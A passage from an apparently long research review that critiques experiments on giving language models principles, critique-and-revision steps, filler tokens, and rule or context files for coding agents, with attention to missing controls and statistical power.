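Raw records account for 82 per cent of the total gain with Qwen and 96 per cent with DeepSeek. Principles in their original wording slightly lowered both scores. Adapting the principles takes an extra model call, so the small gain from that step may come partly from the added analysis.

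The gains of 15 and 30 points from raw records show that experience is better than no experience, but not how much it matters which experience the agent retrieves, because no arm retrieved records of irrelevant tasks. Any record might teach the agent which commands the simulated world accepts, and that would help with almost every task.

### Matched law articles and matched constitutional principles

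*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) used articles of the French penal code as principles. A classifier assigns each harmful request to one or more of five themes, such as fraud or violence, and the model critiques and revises its answer once using the articles for those themes. The paper compared this with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method, which draws a principle at random for each critique, and ran that method for four rounds. GPT-5 judged the answers to 1,000 adversarial requests.

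| Model | Harmful at first (%) | After four rounds with random principles (%) | After one round with matched articles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6 | 29.5 | 21.8 |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3 | 14.9 | 5.0 |

The matched articles did better with a quarter of the critique rounds, so extra critique can't explain their lead. But the two arms also had different instructions. The legal arm's revision prompt included an instruction to remove anything that might encourage harmful, unethical or illegal acts, even in fiction. Adversarial requests often use a fictional framing, so that instruction may have produced much of the gain with any articles, or none.

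Delage and colleagues didn't run a control with mismatched articles, which would keep the prompts and the single round but pair, for example, a request about violence with the article on discrimination. They also leave open whether the name of the theme would be enough without the text of the law, although they say preliminary evidence favours including the text, particularly for weaker models.

They measured retrieval, which few studies do. People checked 278 of the classifications, and for the five themes precision ranged from 89 to 100 per cent and recall from 95 to 100. These figures cover themes, not individual articles. A request correctly labelled as fraud brings in six articles, some of which may have nothing to do with the request, so the share of relevant articles could be much lower than the share of correct labels.

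In the Alignment Forum pilot mentioned in connection with SPRI, Naik (2024) found almost no difference between matched and random constitutional principles with equal amounts of training data, but the design made a difference hard to detect. Only about 40 per cent of the examples had a matched principle, and half of the 16 principles in the constitution concern harm. If harm was the main problem in the drafts, a random principle would have fitted half the time, and the two arms would have differed in fit on only about a fifth of their examples. The pilot therefore provides very weak evidence about whether matching works.

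### Hard questions are harder to match

Comparing the questions that received a fitting principle with those that didn't can give a badly wrong answer, although it needs no new model runs once the principles are labeled for fit.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, half are easy and half are hard. The model correctly answers 90 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones, whatever principle it receives. The retriever finds a fitting principle for 90 per cent of the easy questions and 50 per cent of the hard ones. The questions with fitting principles are then 450 easy and 250 hard, and the model gets 76 per cent of them right. The other questions are 50 easy and 250 hard, and it gets 57 per cent of them right. The fitting principles appear to add 19 points, but the gap comes entirely from the larger share of easy questions in the first group.

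Real questions show this kind of pattern. *GRADE* (2025) grouped questions by the number of reasoning steps they required. Within each group, accuracy tended to fall as the supporting text became harder to retrieve. *GRADE* attributes the fall to retrieval, but a question that is only loosely related to its supporting text may be harder to answer even with the right text. The retriever also matters. In *Quantifying Memorization and Parametric Response Rates in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (2025), accuracy was related to question complexity when GPT-4o did the retrieving, but complexity made little difference with a retriever trained for the task.

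Subtracting each question's score without a principle removes the false gap in the invented example, but it doesn't solve the problem when hard questions have more to gain. Suppose a fitting principle corrects half of the model's mistakes and a wrong one does nothing. Easy questions gain 5 points from a fitting principle and hard ones gain 25, so the oracle arm gains 15 on average. The retriever finds a fitting principle for 70 per cent of questions, but these are mostly easy ones, so its arm gains only 8.5. The shortcut used for GPT-4's law scores would then give *p* = 8.5/15, or 0.57, when the true value is 0.70. The implied shares in the law example could be wrong for the same reason, even if we knew what a wrong rule does.

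### Corrupting retrieval at random

A better method is to make retrieval fail on purpose, on questions chosen by lot. It takes three steps:

1. Retrieve a principle for each question as usual, or start with the oracle principle.
2. For a random share *r* of the questions, replace the principle with one retrieved for a different question, of similar length and format.
3. Run every question through the same steps and compare the two groups.

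The draw takes no account of difficulty, so both groups have the same mix of easy and hard questions apart from chance. Any remaining difference in scores comes from the replacement. If each prompt holds one principle, the expected score falls in a straight line from *S*(0) with no corruption to *S*(1) with full corruption:

*S*(*r*) = *S*(0) − *r* × [*S*(0) − *S*(1)].

Intermediate rates then add no information, and running every question both ways is more efficient. Intermediate rates become useful when a prompt holds several principles and the researcher replaces each one separately, because the score may stay level until the researcher replaces the last fitting principle.

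Replacing half of the oracle rules with wrong ones would show whether wrong rules hurt or help GPT-4 on the generated law questions, which the published scores can't show. The expected score is 88.6 if a wrong rule lowers the score by 5 points, 91.1 if it has no effect, and 93.6 if it raises the score by 5. Replacing all the rules would double the gaps between these predictions. The test would still need an arm with no rules to separate the benefit of right rules from the harm of wrong ones, and people should check that the replacement rules don't fit the questions by chance.

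The choice of replacement matters as well, since a real retriever's mistakes tend to be near misses. *ANN Search* (2026) offers a model for this. It tested search software that saves time by returning approximately the closest texts, and had a language model answer the same questions at several set levels of recall. The replacements were close to the right texts, and for three of the datasets the model's answers were judged against answers written by people.

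*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested questions about a database of linked facts. Each prompt held 50 facts, and set shares of those not needed for the answer were replaced with facts from another question. This did no measurable harm. When the needed facts were missing, the score for matching the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to 0.231 with a permissive prompt and 0.005 with a strict one. So the harm from bad retrieval also depends on how firmly the prompt tells the model to rely on what it receives, and a wrong principle does more harm in a system that orders the model to obey its principles.

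For factual questions, then, it seems wise to retrieve generously and accept some irrelevant text. Moral principles may be different, because a model can easily ignore an irrelevant fact but may try to follow an irrelevant instruction. The large drop on CultureBank suggests that they are. *Align on the Fly* already has oracle rules, and Statutory AI has a fixed list of articles for each theme, so shuffling principles between questions in either setup could test this.

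## How much critique, revision and extra tokens add by themselves

Corrupting retrieval changes the principle but keeps every step the same. To measure the effect of the steps, a researcher must instead keep the principles fixed and add or remove critique. But a critique-and-revise step adds several things besides criticism. Suppose a model has advised the family to let the father with early dementia decide for himself whether to drive, and a second call has it criticise and rewrite that advice. The rewrite could be better for any of four reasons.

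| What the extra step supplies | How it could improve the advice | A control that supplies it without critique |
|---|---|---|
| More computation | The model processes more text before it commits to an answer | Meaningless filler before the answer |
| A second attempt | The new answer may happen to be better | Ask the same question again |
| A choice among attempts | The better of two answers survives | Several answers, then a vote or a selection |
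| Missing instructions | The critique prompt mentions other road users and the first prompt didn't | Put the instruction in the first prompt |

Critique deserves credit only for what it adds beyond these controls.

### Computation without meaning

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so any text before the answer lets the model do more computation. Researchers can test whether this extra computation alone helps by putting meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, before the answer. Tests on commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 found no gain.

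Newer models do gain from filler tokens, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported in late 2025 for several versions of Gemini and Claude. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites one of his results, in which 300 counting tokens (1, 2, 3 and so on) raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent on questions that link three facts. The paper also reports gains in two large open models, which had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The table gives accuracy with and without filler.

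| Task | DeepSeek V3 (%) | Kimi K2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54 → 72 | no data |
| Add two recalled facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Give one letter of a name the model must first work out | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The models do process the question at the dots. When Brauer and colleagues copied the internal states at those positions from one question to another, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers.

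Filler placed before the question didn't help. In these models a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so computation on text that precedes the question can't use the question. Many systems that use principle-conditioned prompting put their principles in a system prompt, ahead of the question, so the extra length of those principles probably adds no useful computation. The extra tokens in a critique could add some, because they come after the question.

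Critique prompts also tend to repeat the question, which can help because the model can use the end of the question to interpret the start on a second reading. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested this by sending the prompt twice in a row. Without reasoning, the models did better in 47 of 70 tests and worse in none. With reasoning, the effect was neutral to slightly positive.

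Filler can also lower accuracy, so it isn't automatically a neutral control. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) tested six kinds of filler on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model gained up to 12.4 percentage points, and larger ones generally gained less. But more than 64 padding tokens severely lowered the accuracy of most models. With more than 1,024 filler tokens of almost any kind, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to 20 to 30 per cent, which is about what guessing would achieve, since most of the questions had four options.

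Neither filler study tested open-ended advice. I expect filler to matter much less there, because a model already does a lot of computation while writing 300 words about the father's driving, and even more if it reasons before answering.

### Second attempts and late instructions

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9 to 74.7 per cent on school maths problems and from 75.8 to 41.8 per cent on common-sense questions. GPT-4's fell from 95.5 to 89.0 per cent on the maths problems. The models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. These models are long out of date, but the flaws the researchers found in earlier experiments can still occur.

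Earlier papers had reported gains on the same tests because they used the answer key to stop revision once the answer was right. With that rule, GPT-3.5's score rose to 84.3 per cent on maths and 89.7 per cent on common sense. But revising only wrong answers can't lower the score, and even random guessing would raise it. The gain came largely from using the answer key to choose among attempts.

Models can also choose among attempts without an answer key. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated the maths problems over two rounds, they produced nine responses per problem and scored 83.0 per cent. This was better than the 76.7 per cent from a single answer, but worse than the 88.2 per cent from a majority vote over the same number of independent answers.

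The finding most relevant to principles comes from a writing task in which the model had to use all of 20 to 30 given concepts and was scored on the share it included. The original prompt didn't make clear that every concept had to appear, while the feedback prompt had the model identify the missing ones. In a rerun by Huang and colleagues, self-correction raised coverage from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent, using seven calls. When they added one sentence to the original prompt requesting a paragraph that included all the concepts, a single call reached 81.8 per cent, and self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1 per cent.

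Some principle-based methods have the same weakness. The original Constitutional AI procedure shows the model a principle only when asking it to critique a draft, so the revision may be better only because the prompt now states what people want. The procedure lacks a comparison test that puts the same principle in the first prompt and skips the critique.

Huang and colleagues studied reasoning, and note that self-correction has worked better for changing the style or safety of an answer. That is plausible, because a missing apology is much easier to spot than a mistake in one's own algebra. Their result therefore doesn't settle whether critique helps a model follow principles.

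### Reflect with the principles held fixed

Reflect is a better test because the model receives every principle before it writes its draft. Bell and colleagues compared that draft with the final answer after self-evaluation, critique and revision. They used 500 prompts from each of two datasets designed to elicit harmful answers, with a separate list of principles for each dataset. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

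| Dataset | Model | Violations with principles in the prompt (%) | Violations with Reflect (%) | Change in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | GPT-4.1-Mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | +0.10 |
| SafeRLHF | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3 | 13.3 | +1.26 |
| SafeRLHF | Mistral-7B | 4.0 | 2.9 | +0.04 |
| HH-RLHF | GPT-4.1-Mini | 10.4 | 2.0 | +0.37 |
| HH-RLHF | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 16.9 | 6.0 | +0.46 |
| HH-RLHF | Mistral-7B | 13.8 | 7.7 | +0.22 |

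All six improvements are statistically significant. The critique step helped most where the draft was poor. Within the GPT-4.1 family, it raised the mean score by 0.07 for GPT-4.1, 0.10 for Mini and 0.51 for Nano, the smallest model. Part of this pattern is a ceiling effect, since GPT-4.1's drafts already averaged 4.85 out of 5 and had little room to improve.

The scores measure compliance with the principles, and Bell and colleagues chose principles that models don't normally follow, such as using gentle humour or including postcolonial critiques. One principle is to mention major events in American history. For a parent who wanted to motivate a child to do chores, Mistral drafted a sensible checklist, which scored 1 on this principle. After the critique, the revised answer cited families in the Great Depression as an example of teamwork. It followed the principle better, but I doubt the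 parent would have found it more useful.

On questions with an answer key, critique made almost no difference to accuracy. GPT-4.1-Mini answered 95.00 per cent of 1,319 maths problems correctly with the principles in its prompt and 95.07 per cent with Reflect, a gain of one problem. On a general knowledge test, both versions scored 85.8 per cent on one set of 500 questions, and Reflect got one fewer right on another set of 285. These results suggest that Reflect doesn't damage accuracy, but they give no sign that the extra steps improve thinking in general. However, the model was told to critique its answers against the principles, not to check its sums.

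Bell and colleagues also adapted self-refine, which normally uses no external principle, by including the principles in its critique and scoring prompts. They ran this version with GPT-4.1-Mini on the unusual SafeRLHF principles and on the familiar principles of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | Unusual principles: tokens | Unusual principles: violations (%) | Familiar principles: tokens | Familiar principles: violations (%) |
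|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in the prompt | 742 | 7.72 | 159 | 0.27 |
| Reflect | 3,717 | 3.45 | 591 | 0.20 |
| Adapted self-refine, one cycle | 7,277 | 1.84 | 4,502 | 0.60 |
| Adapted self-refine, full | 20,744 | 1.40 | 9,267 | 0.53 |

On the unusual principles, one cycle of self-refine had just over half as many violations as Reflect, though Bell and colleagues call the two methods' violation rates comparable and emphasise that Reflect uses far fewer tokens. More steps improved compliance, but with diminishing returns. Reflect cut the violation rate by 4.3 points with about 3,000 extra tokens, while going from one cycle of self-refine to the full version cut it by 0.4 points with about 13,500. Some of self-refine's advantage may come from its prompts, which had more worked examples and stricter scoring.

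Violations of the familiar principles were so rare that there was almost nothing left to fix. If the test again had 500 prompts, the four rates correspond to 4, 3, 9 and 8 violations among 1,500 ratings, too few to rank the methods.

### Training a model to reflect

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* trains models to draft, critique and rewrite in one pass. The models first imitate worked examples, in which GPT-4.1 wrote most of the critiques and revisions. Reinforcement learning then rewards a model when a judge prefers its revision to its draft. The trained models won 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of comparisons against system prompting, and 66.8 to 86.9 per cent against untrained versions prompted to critique and revise.

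The win rates against system prompting reflect both training and extra steps. In the comparison with prompted reflection, both sides critique, so the trained models' lead owes more to training. However, the trained models also revised more often, over 90 per cent of the time, compared with 21 to 99 per cent for the prompted ones, depending on the model.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* tries to remove this difference by comparing only cases where both sides revised. For Tulu-3-8B, the win rate fell only slightly, from 86.9 to 82.9 per cent. For Olmo-3.1-32B, it fell from 84.5 to 58.6 per cent (margin of error 10.7 points), so most of that model's lead may come from revising more often. The check is imperfect because the prompted model chose which answers to revise, and those are unlikely to be typical.

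The trained models' final answers were also twice as long on average, at 568 tokens against 284. Length doesn't seem to explain the wins over prompted reflection, since the win rates stayed much the same among pairs where the trained model's answer was shorter. Every reasoning trace contains the trained model's draft, so a judge could measure the step effect more cleanly by comparing that draft with the final answer, which would hold both training and principles fixed.

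### What critique does without principles

Reflect and Reflect-Reasoning both measure what critique adds when the principles are already in the prompt. In the notation from the start of the report, this is Y(principles, critique) − Y(principles, direct). Neither experiment reports Y(none, critique), so they can't show what critique does without principles, or how much the effect of each depends on the other.

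Bell and colleagues provide three of the four scores needed, though not in one table. In a separate test of fine-tuning, they scored GPT-4.1-Mini against the SafeRLHF principles without showing the model those principles.

| GPT-4.1-Mini, mean score out of 5 | Direct answer | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|
| No principles | 1.68 | no data |
| Twelve principles | 4.55 | 4.65 |

If the prompts were the same in both tests, adding the principles raised the score by 2.87 points and then adding critique raised it by another 0.10. The principles, when added first, therefore account for about 97 per cent of the combined gain. This share is little evidence of whether principles improve answers, because the scores measure compliance. It would also be lower for Claude Haiku 3.5, for which critique alone added 1.26 points.

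The empty cell is probably close to 1.68. When Bell and colleagues first ran self-refine without adapting its prompts, the feedback sometimes followed values the model already had, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and this hurt its performance on their principles. They give no scores for that version, but the observation suggests that critique moves an answer towards whatever standard the model is applying. If so, the interaction between content and critique would be positive for unusual principles. For familiar ones, such as honesty, critique without principles might do nearly as well as critique with them.

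### Principles filtered by the right answer

Writing principles also adds a step, because the model analyses the question before answering it. Liu, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tested this step in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). Models had to pick the best of two or more answers to a question, as a reward model does when it supplies the training signal for another model. The table shows how often each model picked correctly on a set of difficult chat questions and on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions.

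| Principles the model used | GPT-4o, chat (%) | GPT-4o, IFEval (%) | Gemma-2-27B, chat (%) | Gemma-2-27B, IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Written by the model itself | 75.9 | 55.6 | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Written by GPT-4o, then filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Having GPT-4o write its own principles had no measurable effect. Doing the same with Gemma added 4.9 points on the chat questions and nothing on IFEval. The gain on chat could come from the principles or from the added analysis, and the experiment can't separate the two.

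The filtered principles did better everywhere, and Liu and colleagues conclude that proper principles guide a judge to better verdicts. But the filter used the correct answers. For each question, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers four times, and the researchers kept the principles that had led to the right verdict. Suppose the better of two answers is the shorter one. One attempt might produce a principle favouring detail and another a principle favouring brevity, and the filter would keep the second. That principle hints at which answer to pick on this question, but it may not be a better standard for judging answers in general.

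The filtered arm therefore shows that the content of a principle can change a verdict, and gives a rough idea of how much a system might gain if it always chose good principles. It doesn't show that a system could find those principles without the answer key. Gemma also had help from a stronger model, GPT-4o, which wrote the filtered principles. Even with the filtered principles, GPT-4o improved by less than two points on either test.

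A later experiment in the same paper avoids the filter. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Gemma, called DeepSeek-GRM-27B, to write principles and then judge answers by them. With these principles, GPT-4o scored 78.1 per cent on chat and 58.3 on IFEval, 2.2 and 2.7 points more than with its own. Because GPT-4o had principles in both conditions, this comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of their content. However, DeepSeek-GRM-27B had seen the answers under comparison and was trained to reach correct verdicts, so its principles may reveal which answer it preferred. Applying them to fresh answers to the same questions would test this.

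Liu and colleagues also removed principle-writing from the trained model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, and its average score over four benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5. This removed both the principles' content and the tokens spent writing them, but extra attempts are an unlikely explanation for the difference. Without principles, the model reached only 68.0 even when it combined the scores from eight separate judgements, compared with 69.9 from one judgement with principles. Long reasoning wasn't a substitute either. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that used far more tokens, scored 84.9 on a sample from one of the benchmarks, while DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 86.0 on the full set. However, R1 is a different model, and it did much better on the questions that needed heavy reasoning.

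The missing control is a model trained in the same way to write a free-form analysis of the answers, without being told to state principles. If it also scored 69.9, the benefit would come from analysing the answers before judging them, and stating principles would be just one way to do that analysis.

### What a fair rival gets

The size of a compute-matched baseline depends on whether it matches attempts, calls or tokens. With GPT-4.1-Mini and the unusual principles, Reflect makes at most two attempts at an answer and three calls, but uses about 3,700 tokens, which is as many as five direct answers use. Matching only attempts would give the baseline two answers, while matching tokens would give it five, or perhaps three and a final call to choose among them.

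Rough arithmetic suggests that choosing the best of several answers, known as best-of-*n*, could be a strong alternative to critique. GPT-4.1-Mini violated 7.7 per cent of principles in its direct answers. If violations fell at random and the model always chose the answer with the fewest, the best of three would violate about 2.1 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for Reflect. The real figure would be higher, because a model that omits the gentle humour once will probably omit it again, and models don't judge their own answers perfectly. Critique may well be better at supplying something that every draft lacks. But Bell and colleagues didn't test best-of-*n*, so we can't tell how much of Reflect's gain depends on critique.

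Majority voting is the natural baseline when answers are short and easy to compare, as in the maths problems. Advice about the father's driving will vary between attempts, so best-of-*n* suits it better, but this requires a way to select the best attempt. Selecting with the judge that gives the final scores would favour best-of-*n*, just as the answer key favoured self-correction, because attempts would be selected directly for the measured outcome. The model's own self-evaluation, which Reflect already uses to decide whether to revise, would be fairer. A test of the step effect should also include the same principles in the prompt for every attempt.

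Tokens are the most complete measure of the three, but input and output tokens need separate counts. The Reflect-Reasoning models used fewer total tokens than prompted reflection, averaging 2,148 against 3,487, because their input didn't repeat the principles and the draft at each step. But they generated more output tokens, 1,424 against 805. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, so which method is cheaper depends on the prices.

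Arms matched on one quantity can still differ in others. For example, SPRI's self-refine arm had enough calls but no separate critic. The first prompt also needs as much care as the critique prompt, as the missing sentence in the writing task shows.

### When a principle works by making the model think

One objection to matching the two arms on length is that a good principle may work by prompting useful reasoning. The principle about establishing the danger might lead a model to consider when the father last had his driving assessed, whether he gets lost, and who else could drive him. That takes more tokens than applying a principle about sharing credit with co-authors. Forcing both arms to the same length would then remove part of the principle's effect from the comparison.

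The objection is correct about cause and effect. If swapping one principle for another makes the model think for longer, and the longer thinking improves the answer, the swap caused the improvement. In the invented example from the start of the report, critique scored 67 with a random principle and 75 with a matched one. Suppose the matched arm used 600 tokens of reasoning and the random arm 400, and a third arm, with the random principle and an instruction to reason for about 600 tokens, scored 69. The content effect is still 8 points, but 2 of those points were available from longer reasoning without a fitting principle. Knowing this is useful to an operator who would otherwise have to build a retrieval system. Cutting the matched arm to 400 tokens could give a different split, because length and content may interact just as critique and content do.

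Fixing the length also removes less than the objection suggests, because the principle can still change what the model reasons about. Six hundred tokens on whether the father gets lost help the family more than six hundred on the general importance of respect, and a principle that fits the case keeps that advantage when lengths are equal.

A stricter control would tell the model to assess the danger before it answers, without giving it the principle. But that instruction restates half of the principle. If the two prompts performed equally well, that would show that the rest of the principle's wording adds nothing, but it wouldn't prove that content doesn't matter.

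It therefore makes sense to give every arm the same token limit and let each use as much of it as it needs. The difference in scores is then the total effect of the principle under a fair budget, and it should be reported with the number of tokens each arm used. A second test can add an arm with a forced length, to show how much of the effect longer reasoning would have produced without the principle. Comparing only finished answers of similar length is not a good substitute, because an answer's length depends partly on the principle and partly on how hard the question was.

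## When random rules work as well as chosen ones

A principle that prompts useful reasoning still works through its content. More radically, the content may hardly matter, because any set of instructions may make a model take more care. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context priming and proposes it to explain an experiment with the coding agent Claude Code, the one Giampieri cites. The experiment tested rule files, which the agent loads at the start of every session and which contain instructions such as "run tests before committing". Randomly drawn rule files did as well as hand-written ones.

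### Eight arms on 58 bug fixes

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects. The agent has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. The agent solves many of these tasks every time and others never, whatever the rules, so Zhang and colleagues first ran all 500 three times without rules and kept 58 that the agent had solved once or twice. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, then attempted each of the 58 once in each of eight arms.

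| Rule file | Tasks solved (of 58) | Solved (%) | Tasks gained and lost against no rules | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 50.0 | | |
| Random: three files drawn from public projects | 37 | 63.8 | +12, −4 | 0.08 |
| Curated: best practices, written by hand | 37 | 63.8 | +14, −6 | 0.12 |
| Popular: public files with the most stars | 35 | 60.3 | +18, −12 | 0.36 |
| Mismatched: rules for another kind of programming | 34 | 58.6 | +15, −10 | 0.42 |
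| Matched: rules for the same kind of programming | 33 | 56.9 | +11, −7 | 0.48 |
| Shuffled: the popular rules, sentences in random order | 33 | 56.9 | +13, −9 | 0.52 |
| Native: files already in Claude Code's own format | 33 | 56.9 | +15, −11 | 0.56 |

Every rule file beat having no rules, random files tied with curated ones, and mismatched rules completed one more task than matched ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having rules matters far more than what the rules recommend.

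Even taken at face value, the scores could have explanations other than priming. The random files came from a pool of coding rules, and a file written for a website project can still include advice to run the tests, so some of the "wrong" rules probably fitted. Shuffling the sentences changes little when they are independent rules. An arm with neutral text would have helped, as would one with a single sentence such as "follow best practices". Zhang and colleagues propose the single-sentence arm as a sharper test for future work.

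### A baseline that was probably too low

None of the seven gains is statistically significant, and a test across all eight arms, including the one without rules, found no sign that any of them differed (*p* = 0.70). If that result is evidence that random rules work as well as curated ones, it is equally evidence that using no rules works just as well.

Zhang and colleagues cite the improvement in all seven arms as evidence that rules help. The chance of seven coin tosses all coming up heads is 1 in 128, which gives *p* = 0.008. But the seven improvements aren't independent, because each is measured against the same 58 attempts without rules, so bad luck in those attempts would make all seven rule files look good.

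If rules have no effect, the eight scores are effectively eight runs of the same agent on the same tasks, and each run is equally likely to score lowest. The no-rule run would then come last about one time in eight by chance, so its last place is weak evidence that rules help.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the no-rule run was unlucky, and that random rules may have matched curated ones because neither had much effect. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent solved 60.3 per cent without rules, while the seven arms with rules in the first experiment averaged 59.6 per cent. (Zhang and colleagues describe the 60.3 as an average over three runs, although the number of conditions they list allows for only one.) In a third comparison, on 35 tasks, the agent solved 65.7 per cent with 18 curated rules and between 68.6 and 74.3 per cent with none.

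In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of rules from 1 to 50 and found no clear trend. With a single randomly drawn rule, the score differed by up to 17 points between draws. They attribute this to which rule was drawn, which would mean that a rule's content matters a great deal. If the difference was instead due to chance, then chance can produce a larger gap than the 13.8 points they credit to rules. Giampieri's score varied by only 3.3 points between batches with the setup unchanged, but swings should be larger here because Zhang and colleagues picked tasks that the agent solves on only some attempts.

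### How many tasks a tie needs

A tie is informative only if the experiment could have detected a difference. When both arms attempt the same pass-or-fail tasks, the number of tasks needed is easy to estimate. Let *d* be the share of tasks on which the arms disagree, and δ the difference in pass rates that the researcher wants to detect. A task counts +1 if only the first arm passes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they agree. The average over *n* tasks has a standard error of about √(*d*/*n*).

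To have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, so

*n* ≈ 7.84 × *d* / δ².

The random arm and the no-rule arm disagreed on 16 of 58 tasks, so *d* was 0.276. This was the lowest of the seven values, which averaged 0.387.

| Difference sought (points) | Tasks needed if *d* = 0.276 | Tasks needed if *d* = 0.387 |
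|---|---|---|
| 5 | 870 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 220 | 300 |
| 15 | 96 | 135 |
| 20 | 54 | 76 |

With 58 tasks, the smallest difference that the experiment could reliably detect was about 19 points with the lower *d*, or 23 with the average *d*. Zhang and colleagues put it at about 15. By the formula, the experiment would detect a true difference of 15 points a little under 60 per cent of the time, even with the lower *d*.

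The tie between random and curated rules is therefore weak evidence that they work equally well. The paper doesn't give the number of tasks on which those two arms disagreed. If it was also 16, the 95 per cent interval around their difference runs from about −14 to +14 points. Careful selection could add as much as the whole gain that Zhang and colleagues attribute to having rules, and this experiment would probably not have detected it.

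To show that two arms are equivalent, a researcher chooses a margin, such as 5 points, below which a difference wouldn't matter in practice, and then shows that the confidence interval around the measured difference lies entirely within it. With a 5-point margin, this takes about 950 tasks for an 80 per cent chance of success if the true difference is zero and *d* is 0.276. The margin also has to be well below the effect under discussion, because showing that random and curated rules are within 15 points of each other wouldn't help explain a 14-point gain.

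### Context files that changed the work but not the result

Larger experiments have found little benefit from similar files. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested context files, which describe a project to a coding agent and tell it how to work on it. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and on 138 from smaller ones whose developers had written such files. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 on the second. The developers' own files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes is significant, but the model-written files raised costs by at least 20 per cent.

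The agents' behavior in this study counts against context priming, because they seemed to take more care when given a context file but their success rate hardly changed. They ran more tests and searched and read more files, and GPT-5.2 used up to 22 per cent more reasoning tokens. Some of the extra work came from following particular instructions, so the agents were reading the content. For example, they used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise.

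The files' content also affected success somewhat. Success was about 4 points higher with the developers' files than with model-written ones (*p* = 0.038), though this was one of four comparisons. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the projects, model-written files raised success by 2.7 points on average. That makes sense if most context files repeat what an agent can already find.

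In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks, 15 of which both attempted, with no context file, with the whole file in the prompt, and with a set of topic pages to consult when needed. Claude Code passed 53 to 56 per cent of attempts in every condition, and Codex passed 53 to 59 per cent, doing best with no file. Khatri examined the near misses and found that the agents had usually failed because they lacked skill. In one case, the agent knew the rule about which arguments to reject but implemented the check incorrectly, an error that a project guide is unlikely to fix.

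Khatri also reports an equivalence analysis that limits the effect to under 10 points for Claude Code and under 15 for Codex, but rightly adds that 17 tasks are too few for a firm claim. On most of the tasks, an agent either always succeeded or always failed, so the pass rates could hardly have moved. By Khatri's simulations, detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Going from 3 to 10 attempts per task raised the simulated chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13 to 58 per cent, so repeats are evidently worth having, although Khatri writes that they barely help. They can't show whether a result holds for other tasks.

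In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) ran the most direct test of priming. They gave four models 1,000 web development tasks with no skill file, with one that fitted the project, or with an equally long one that didn't. All the skills concerned web development, so even the irrelevant ones should have primed an agent to work like a professional. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of tasks solved within two attempts.

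| Model | Fitting skill against none | Irrelevant skill against none | Fitting against irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

If priming were at work, the middle column would show gains, but extra text clearly hurt two of the models and made little difference to the others. Zhang and colleagues tested a different model, so both results could be right, but if instructions generally made agents more careful, the effect should have appeared in at least one of these models.

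The average scores for the fitting skill and the irrelevant one were always within 1.5 points of each other (last column), but an average difference near zero can hide effects in both directions. On one project, a fitting skill with instructions to give page elements text and make them visible raised Sonnet's score from 0 to 18 per cent, while the irrelevant skill left it at 0. On another, a fitting skill included an instruction to name buttons after the operation they perform. Sonnet called a button "Create Blog Post", the automatic test confused it with the heading "Create Blog", and every later task in the sequence failed. Yang and Fan found that a skill's effect on one model barely predicted its effect on another. This could be due to real differences between models, but it could also be due to chance, since Sonnet's overall score varied by about 4 points between repeated runs.

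*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) compared 3,920 pairs of task runs, with and without skills, and found that the few helpful skills supplied procedures the agent would otherwise have left out. The largest gain was 17.7 points.

### Prohibitions and positive directives

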